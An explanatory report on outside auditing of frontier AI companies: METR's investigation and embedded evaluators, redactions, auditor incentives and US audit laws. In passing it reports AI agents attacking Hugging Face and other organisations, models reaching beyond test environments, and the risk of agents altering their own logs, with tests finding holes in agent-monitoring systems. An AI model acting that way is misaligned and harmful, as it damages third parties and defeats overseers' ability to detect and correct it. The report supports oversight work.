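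The hard part of investigating a known incident is explaining why it happened. OpenAI might prevent a repeat by redesigning the evaluation if the agents attacked because of how it worked, but a redesign would do little if they would break rules in pursuit of many other goals. METR's conclusion about why the agents attacked is therefore more useful than its count of agents, but also less certain, because models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable.

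Investigators also need trustworthy records. In July, METR set out the questions that outside investigations of AI misbehaviour should answer and the access they might require. In October, it warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect agent-logging tools as critical security infrastructure. If an agent can alter its own logs, even an investigator with full access may reach the wrong conclusion.

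This kind of work can only examine incidents that somebody notices. Here, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. If an agent had done similar damage inside OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no victim with a reason to make it public.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to admit such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

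Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work under these terms. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

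Evaluators who work in a company's offices for months can learn what to ask for, which is the main advantage over a one-off audit. They are more likely to hear about an undisclosed model or an internal forecast, and to notice when the company changes a system.

CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge those redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar publication rights but receive less information.

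These terms followed a dispute over publication. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a post on its approach to risk assessment, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may be reluctant to criticise a launch decision in front of the manager who made it.

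The companies have some reason to fear leaks. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have processes that have been examined for decades, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. His objection seems right if the aim is to audit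 the whole company, but it is less of a problem if the team picks a few important questions and says clearly what it left out. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it.

OpenAI's pledge has produced less so far. In October, UA.News still described OpenAI's version as a promise. The closest work METR has published since then is a project from 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee had also found several in a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March. In both projects, outsiders had access to important internal systems, but only for a fixed period and a single purpose, which falls short of what Altman pledged.

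### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a frontier AI company to date is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

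This was an early example of embedded work, but it did not come out of Amodei's commitment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company began the process with METR earlier in the year and that it is separate from the embedded evaluators. The METR process also had different redaction rules.

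METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, the amount of code staff produced, and internal surveys and documents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

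Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believes they are the company's best-informed people on the subject. Without their help, METR probably could not have understood so much in eleven weeks, but part of the evidence therefore came from the company under assessment. The work's access and methods look closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The work covered one question and did not attempt to audit Anthropic's safeguards as a whole.

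METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though some disagreement remained.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

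That interval makes the estimate look more secure than it is. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may be a poor measure of how fast models are improving at messier work.

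Internal access changed the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by codename and says their training finished between July and October. An evaluator who looked only at released models would have missed the most recent evidence.

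METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now working at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed.

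Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The project would take about 54% as long as before, making it only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls and METR's estimate could therefore both be roughly right.

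METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. This is a good argument for long visits, since an evaluator who left after three weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

### The public report and the private one

On the same day, METR published a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The risk report, from August 2026, is Anthropic's own account of the dangers its models pose. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

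METR read both the public and private versions of the risk report, which gave different impressions, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

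The public sentence may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could easily have thought the figure was well below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report, METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR found this by comparing the company's public and private accounts, and testing the models would not have revealed it.

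Outside reviewers can also help by leaving a record of how a company's account changes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with a list of the differences between the two. Readers can therefore see what METR first objected to.

### The arrangements compared

The table treats METR's eleven-week assessment and the embedded team separately because Anthropic had different rights over publication in each.

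| Arrangement | Who asked for it | Access | Time | Control of publication | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing: AISI on GPT-6 Astra | AISI, with OpenAI's consent | Pre-release model with cyber filters off | Before release | AISI reported its own results | Unrequested attacks on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs |
| Contractor testing: Anthropic's misconfigured tests | The developer | The models, for a set task | One assignment at a time | Usually the developer | Models breached three real organisations |
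| Incident investigation: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | METR and Redwood, in partnership with OpenAI | Evidence of what the agents did, wrote and shared | At most 37 days | METR and Redwood issued their own reports | About 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack |
| High-access assessment: METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | Internal data, unreleased models' scores, about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | METR wrote the report; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Progress about twice as fast as before |
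| Embedded evaluators: METR's team of six | Anthropic, after its September commitment | Similar to that of internal risk teams | Continuing | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Too early to judge |

Evaluators with deeper access have so far had more evidence to withhold. AISI could publish a percentage without revealing how OpenAI builds its models, but METR's best evidence at Anthropic consisted largely of commercial secrets.

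### What redaction does to an audit report

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR had seen and much of its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

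METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish says that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap" to others. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The concern about a roadmap is serious, because if METR is right that faster AI research is dangerous, a detailed public explanation of how Anthropic achieved it could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's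 lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains any particular deletion.

Seeing the redacted evidence might make a reader either more or less confident in the estimate of two. thezvi thinks METR published only what it could and has a better argument than the published evidence shows. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

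METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had explained the problem in an essay giving her own views, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to act like ordinary auditors. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor can confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. Without an agreed method, other experts need to see the evidence so that they can argue about it and improve the methods.

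The strongest argument against accepting an evaluator's conclusion in place of published evidence is probably that evaluators lack standard rules for weighing that evidence. An accountant can keep a client's records private because readers know roughly which rules the accountant applied. METR had to decide for itself how much weight to give a benchmark index, a Slack poll and a set of interviews, and another competent team might have weighed them differently.

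Companies do not always redact so much. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. They may have redacted less because evidence about whether agents misbehave, though embarrassing, is less valuable to a competitor than evidence about how to speed up research.

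The November report gives some reason to think that a company can redact evidence without controlling the conclusion. METR published an unwelcome conclusion about the public risk report while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Readers also learned that the redactions were extensive, which they might not have known if Anthropic had controlled the whole text.

METR's embedded team may be able to publish more than appeared in the November report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, but under the October terms it can redact only narrowly defined categories. UA.News gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples. Anthropic's October announcement also gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly. The November assessment relied heavily on both, so much of the evidence missing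 from that report might still be redacted under the October terms.

Another option is to share the full report without publishing it. thezvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information. A second group of experts, under the same duty of secrecy, could also check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence and whether each redaction was necessary. The public would still have to trust someone's judgement, but it would no longer depend on a single evaluator whose evidence only the company has seen.

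## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Readers who can't see an auditor's evidence have to judge the auditor, and it helps to know what the auditor would lose by reporting something unwelcome. A company may be able to choose, pay and dismiss its auditor. An auditor that accepts no money from the company can still depend on it if the company keeps either of the other two powers.

### How an audit becomes lenient

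When companies pick their own auditors, the auditors can become lenient even if nobody bribes them. Auditors who report few problems get more work, and the rest lose clients or start reporting fewer problems too. Auditors also have little reason to pay for thorough testing when the client prefers a cheap report that finds nothing.

A company can mislead the public even when its auditors are honest if it chooses which of their findings to publish. Suppose each of five competent auditors has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. If their errors are independent, a company that consults all five in private has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one clean report to publish.

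A company can also get a favourable report by narrowing the audit's scope. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to such a scope, runs its tests and issues a good report. The report can be entirely accurate even if the scope left out the most serious risks.

The threat of losing access has a similar effect, because a company that dislikes one report can give its next model to another evaluator. An evaluator that fears this may soften its wording or avoid a sensitive topic, reasoning that a slightly weaker report is better than no future reports. That reasoning could sometimes be right, which makes the pressure hard to resist. Readers can't easily tell when this has happened, because they don't see the questions the evaluator chose not to ask.

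### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's terms of employment affect its honesty comes from a two-year field experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water emissions. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,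 while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
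- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees, this covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

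Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The audit readings were especially inaccurate for suspended particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the re-measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-measurements found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

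Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported more plants just under the particulate limit than the back-checks found. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting better auditors.

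About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on several plants in the comparison group with very high readings. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, but when they capped the most extreme ones, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

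The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked severe penalties if their true readings were reported.

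The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but no randomised comparison tested this. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if back-check staff began to collude with the auditors.

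### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment could be used for AI audits because neither depends on what the auditor is measuring. An AI company that couldn't choose or replace its auditor would have less influence over the findings, and a fee set in advance to cover the full cost of the audit would remove the auditor's incentive to skimp.

Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. Pollution is measured in standard units against a legal limit, and a second team with the same equipment can measure it again within days. A second evaluator could easily rerun a fixed set of tests on the same version of an AI model, which would catch invented or careless results. But the findings that matter most are often judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Repeating METR's work at Anthropic would take another eleven weeks, and two honest teams might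 still disagree. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, as they did in Gujarat, they might learn to give the conventional answer.

A possible substitute is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. For AI, an independent body could give auditors a model deliberately trained to have a fault, or have the company put a false entry in its release records. This would test auditors' skill and honesty on faults that somebody had thought to plant, but would reveal less about their ability to find new ones.

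Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of organisations can audit frontier AI in depth. Frequent reassignment would waste much of what auditors learn about each company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors, such as financial auditors, need time to get to know a client.

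### Enron and the rating agencies

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after concealing debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services. Andersen risked its reputation and its many other clients, and it lost both in the scandal. That risk did not keep its work on Enron honest, perhaps because the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

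Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since most of them earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. The agency had the expertise to give better ratings, so incentives were at least part of the problem.

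In 2002, the US Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to clients, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the client's board. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The client still hires and pays the auditor. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

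### The dispute over METR

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no compensation for its risk assessments. Donations provide most of its income. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

This rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

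Two days after Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged a hidden financial link between METR and Anthropic. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that his post drew nearly five million views, but did not check whether his claims were true. Bass claims that METR ultimately relies on money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation owns Anthropic shares. The money allegedly reaches METR through that foundation, Good Ventures, which Moskovitz has with his wife, Cari Tuna, and through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures. Bass also thinks METR's reviews of Anthropic have been suspiciously positive.

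Moskovitz has said that all of the couple's Anthropic shares are in their foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake is at most 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that the shares went to his organisation.

The link from that money to METR is less clear. METR's public list of funders includes the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from several donors, so it neither confirms nor rules out Bass's claim.

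METR could settle the matter by publishing more. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with AI companies among the subjects of its confidentiality policy, which has six levels of secrecy. Donors may have good reasons to want privacy, but MATS, another nonprofit in the field, is more open. Its *Financial Transparency* gives the date and amount of individual gifts, including $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving that arrived through an intermediary.

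Even if Bass is right about the money, this conflict is weaker than the one in Gujarat. A polluting plant could stop hiring an auditor who told the truth, but Anthropic can't cancel a foundation's grant to METR. The shares could influence METR's findings only if METR expected the foundation to punish it for a report that hurt Anthropic's value. The claims reported by Protos don't establish that METR expects this. Still, with billions of dollars at stake, METR's readers should be able to find out whether the link exists.

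The free use of models is probably a more serious problem, because the companies control it directly. METR receives "significant free tokens" to run the companies' models. It needs this access to test them, but it also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them closer to payment in kind. METR's funding statement doesn't give a dollar value for the tokens, whereas MATS values its free access to OpenAI's products at $120,000. However, METR gets tokens from several competing companies, so it would not lose all of them by offending one.

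Critics have also pointed to personal ties. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. A commenter quoted by Protos notes that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. This matters to METR only if Coefficient Giving is in fact one of its funders.

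METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Outsiders can't verify a general promise like that. Its rule against company money is more useful because a single payment would prove METR had broken it.

METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against the claim that it goes easy on the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. METR also objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".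 In November, METR criticised the public version of Anthropic's August risk report.

These reviews don't rule out more subtle influence. An evaluator can criticize a company's arguments and still judge its overall risk too leniently.

Funding is only part of the question SE Gyges raised in the September 2026 essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR once said, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It does far more now, but Anthropic still chose METR and decides how long it can stay. Protos reported in September that their agreement was for eight weeks. Even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose if it needs the company's approval to continue.

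### Comparing the remedies

The old system in Gujarat had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client, and penalties for false reports. All three are popular proposals for AI, but they failed in Gujarat while plants chose and paid their auditors. They might have worked better if the regulator had checked the reports carefully, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

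Funding audits through a levy and assigning the auditors would change the incentives most. Each AI company would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would choose, pay and, if necessary, dismiss the auditors. Companies would have to be bound to accept the auditor assigned to them. The conflict of interest could reappear in the body that runs the fund, so companies should not control who is appointed to it.

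A maximum term, as in Gujarat, keeps an auditor from growing too close to a client. A guaranteed minimum term protects the auditor from being dismissed after an unfavorable report. Frontier AI audits probably need the minimum more urgently, because evaluators take months to understand a company and currently depend on its consent.

A protected right to publish stops a company from suppressing a report, but the company can still choose a different auditor next time, so the right works best alongside a guaranteed term. The auditor also needs a way to handle legitimate secrets. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it read the unredacted version and assessed how much the redactions covered, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether they were material. This gives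 readers some protection without revealing what the company removed.

Accreditation would exclude unqualified assessors. Desai notes that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. She is also the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements could bring her firm more business and keep out small research groups. Her argument may still be right, since two companies could currently claim to have met the same commitment with audits of very different quality. But accreditation should depend on whether assessors can find faults in AI systems, and experience with established auditing procedures doesn't guarantee that they can. Desai agrees that neither technical skill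 nor auditing experience is enough on its own.

Accountants are already entering this market. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint offering that combines AIUC's certification for AI agents with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls in areas such as security. Desai reports that it includes quarterly retesting, which helps with systems that change after an audit. However, accountants and AIUC both stand to gain if customers come to expect the combined product, and even with better testing, a client can still shop for a lenient assessor.

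Cooling-off periods would bar people from auditing a company they had recently left, or from joining one they had recently audited. In a small field, this could exclude many of the people best able to notice omissions in a company's account. Still, the concern behind these rules is serious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and co-authors suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. A reasonable compromise would be to let former employees advise an audit team on where to look, but leave the conclusions to people without ties to the company. Former employees who still hold shares in the company should sell them before advising, because waiting a year doesn't remove a financial interest.

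Making auditors liable for negligent reports would give them a reason not to be lenient. But a court would have to establish what a competent auditor should have found, which is difficult while audit methods are unsettled. Auditors might respond by filling their reports with qualifications, and nonprofits might leave the field if they couldn't bear the legal risk.

An insurer that commissions an audit has a stronger reason than the developer to want problems found, because it pays the claim if the auditor misses one that causes a covered loss. This incentive works for ordinary losses but not for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $50 million accident, so it has little financial reason to pay for extra testing that might prevent the disaster.

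## Laws and agreements that call for audits

No law required any of the outside evaluations described so far. That will change in Illinois, which in July 2026 became the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Other laws set rules for auditors or make companies publish their safety plans. The White House Accord includes a promise to hire auditors but no penalty for breaking it.

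In the table, a "large developer" is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Subject and criteria of the audit | Who picks the auditor | What the public sees | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether the company's controls work as intended; no common criteria | The company | No duty to publish | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |
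| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Compliance with the law, including the company's own safety framework | The company | Summary and redacted report | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | No audit | – | Safety framework, transparency reports | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | No audit | – | Safety framework, transparency reports | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
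| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Risks of an AI system, by methods the auditor proposes | A company that wants an audit | The state's criteria for auditors | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Internal controls that state law requires | The company | A register of auditors, but not their reports | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
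| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks, against the Act and the voluntary Code | The company; the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model |

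### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
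- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Recent incidents prompted the passage about models breaking into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

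How much the companies promised is unclear, because the Accord mostly describes what companies "should" do. AI Central, an opinion blog, says the 308-word document uses "should" throughout. Saying that companies should hire auditors is, by itself, only an opinion about good practice. But Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a closing sentence in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is a promise, though the Accord gave no deadline for keeping it.

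The Accord doesn't define the auditor's independence. The National Law Review points out that it also doesn't specify how the auditor should test anything or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could probably keep its commitment by hiring a firm it likes and keeping the report private.

According to the White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed on a timetable when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

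On this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will apply. The auditor could help write those standards, but would then be checking its own work. The companies also had only four weeks to find an auditor, so they will probably choose organisations they already know.

### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Senate Bill (SB) 315, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

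The audit tests whether the company follows the rules, not whether its models are safe. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages models it uses only internally. But the Act lets the company set its own thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a company that has followed a weak framework. Outsiders can at least read the framework and criticise it. If the company makes a material change to it, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

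Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. Since the audit concerns compliance, a company could argue that the auditor needs its records but not the model's internals. The company may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These limits protect secrets but would make it hard for an auditor to write a detailed report or defend it later.

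The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the company can still replace its auditor every year. The law also doesn't require the random assignment or back-checks used in Gujarat. It does require the report to list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it, so an auditor who approves bad work risks public embarrassment.

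Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Officials who ask for the report may also receive only a redacted version. Another clause protects unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to have some.

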